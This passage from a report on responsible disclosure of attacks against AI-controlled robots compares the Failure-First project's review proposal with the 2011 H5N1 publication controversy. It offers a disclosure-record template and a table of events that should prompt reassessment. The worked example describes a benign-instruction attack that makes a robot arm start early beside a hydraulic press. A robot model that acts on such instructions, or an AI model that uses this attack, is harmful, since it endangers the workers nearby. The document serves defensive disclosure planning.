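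Failure-First has followed little of this procedure itself. It planned to find two or three outside reviewers but later acknowledged that nobody independent had reviewed its disclosure practices. It also had not systematically assessed the effects of publishing its 141 reports. A larger laboratory might do better, but so far there is no evidence that the procedure works.

### The bird flu precedent

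Failure-First compares its proposal with US biosecurity review after the H5N1 bird flu controversy of 2011. It wrongly credits the controversy with the review process of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the framework of the Fink Report on dangerous biological research, and institutional biosafety committees. The board and the report date from 2004 or earlier, and the committees go back to the 1970s, so the controversy tested a system that already existed.

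Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended the pattern-only option, in which the teams would publish their general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The journals *Science* and *Nature* held the papers while officials discussed how to share the details with scientists who needed them.

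In March 2012 the board looked at revised versions and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. Both papers came out within a few months.

The review did give the authors time to explain their results more clearly, and flu researchers paused this kind of work for about a year. In March 2012, the US government also adopted a policy requiring its agencies to look for such risks in the research they fund.

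Critics still had good reasons to doubt it. The board saw the papers only after the experiments were finished, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. The government never set up a working system for giving the withheld details to selected scientists, which made the pattern-only option hard to carry out. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that the board's second meeting had been arranged in a way that favoured publication.

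These problems matter for robot research, so a team that wants to offer vetted access should set up the system before it needs it. Failure-First's five questions are better timed than the board's review, because a team answers them before starting an experiment, when it can still change the design.

The board could only advise, like Failure-First's outside reviewer. But its advice had influence because the US government funded the research and the journals were willing to wait. When a robotics team picks its own reviewer, the reviewer has no such backing. A conference could provide some by requiring teams that submit a tier 1 paper to include the reviewer's advice and a written reply. The teams would still make the final decision, but the conference would know if they ignored the advice.

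Another difference, according to Failure-First, is that biologists can remove a mutation from a paper and still report a useful result, while a benign-instruction attack has no such removable part. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a researcher can leave out the facts about a particular factory, and the H5N1 case shows that removing details can be difficult in biology too.

### A disclosure record

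A dated record of what a team knew and why it chose to publish or withhold helps the team explain its decision later. Failure-First argues that a researcher could be blamed for publishing an attack that someone then uses, or for keeping quiet about a danger that later injures someone. It cites no court case, so the legal risk is uncertain.

The project's own template has space for the SRDA ratings, the tier, the disclosure recommendation and whether to notify the vendor. It leaves out dates, the people at risk and the outside review. The version below adds them, with invented entries for the arm at the press:

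| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| **Finding** | An ordinary instruction makes the arm start its next task too early |
| **What the team tested** | Model and firmware versions, foam blocks, nobody within reach, 6 early starts in 20 trials |
| **Most dangerous known setting** | A customer's hydraulic press, where one worker could die |
| **What an attacker needs** | To be near the arm and know the timing of the press |
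| **Defences** | No known fix for the model; a sensor in the press within weeks; no press work until then |
| **Already public** | The general idea, but no working example, as of 8 January 2027 |
| **People told** | Factory, safety representative, integrator, robot maker and model provider, all on 11 January 2027 |
| **To publish** | A warning with safety advice, on 25 February 2027 |
| **Available on request** | The foam-block test, for robot makers and safety engineers, from two named people |
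| **Withheld** | The factory's name and the timing of its press, permanently |
| **Outside review** | An industrial safety engineer's advice, and the team's reply |
| **Next review** | 12 July 2027, or earlier if one of the events below occurs |

The entry for withheld material should include a reason and either a date or the word "permanently". Otherwise a temporary decision can become permanent because nobody remembers to review it.

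The next table lists a suggested response to each of six events. Failure-First treats four of them as reasons to reassess a finding. The other two are a change to the robot and a new attack tool.

| Event | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| A new defence appears | Tell owners how to get it, then consider releasing more of the test |
| The robot enters a new kind of workplace | Rate the worst harm again and warn the new users |
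| Another group publishes the attack | Compare its level of detail with the withheld material |
| Someone is hurt, or nearly hurt | Warn other owners at once and offer the details to investigators |
| The maker changes the model or firmware | Repeat the test and update the list of affected versions |
| A new tool makes the attack easier | Rate the attacker's expertise again and bring the warning forward if necessary |

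Publication by another group strengthens the case for full disclosure only for the details that group has released. If the group published a general warning, the team's working prompts are still secret and could help an attacker.

An incident can also be a reason to withhold some details. Owners need an immediate warning, but a detailed account of how the attack worked could help someone copy it before other factories have acted. The team can give that account to investigators first and set a new date for deciding what else to publish.

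The team should name one person to watch for these events. Once a month, that person could search public databases of robot flaws and recent papers, and ask the maker whether it has changed the model or sold the arm for new kinds of work.
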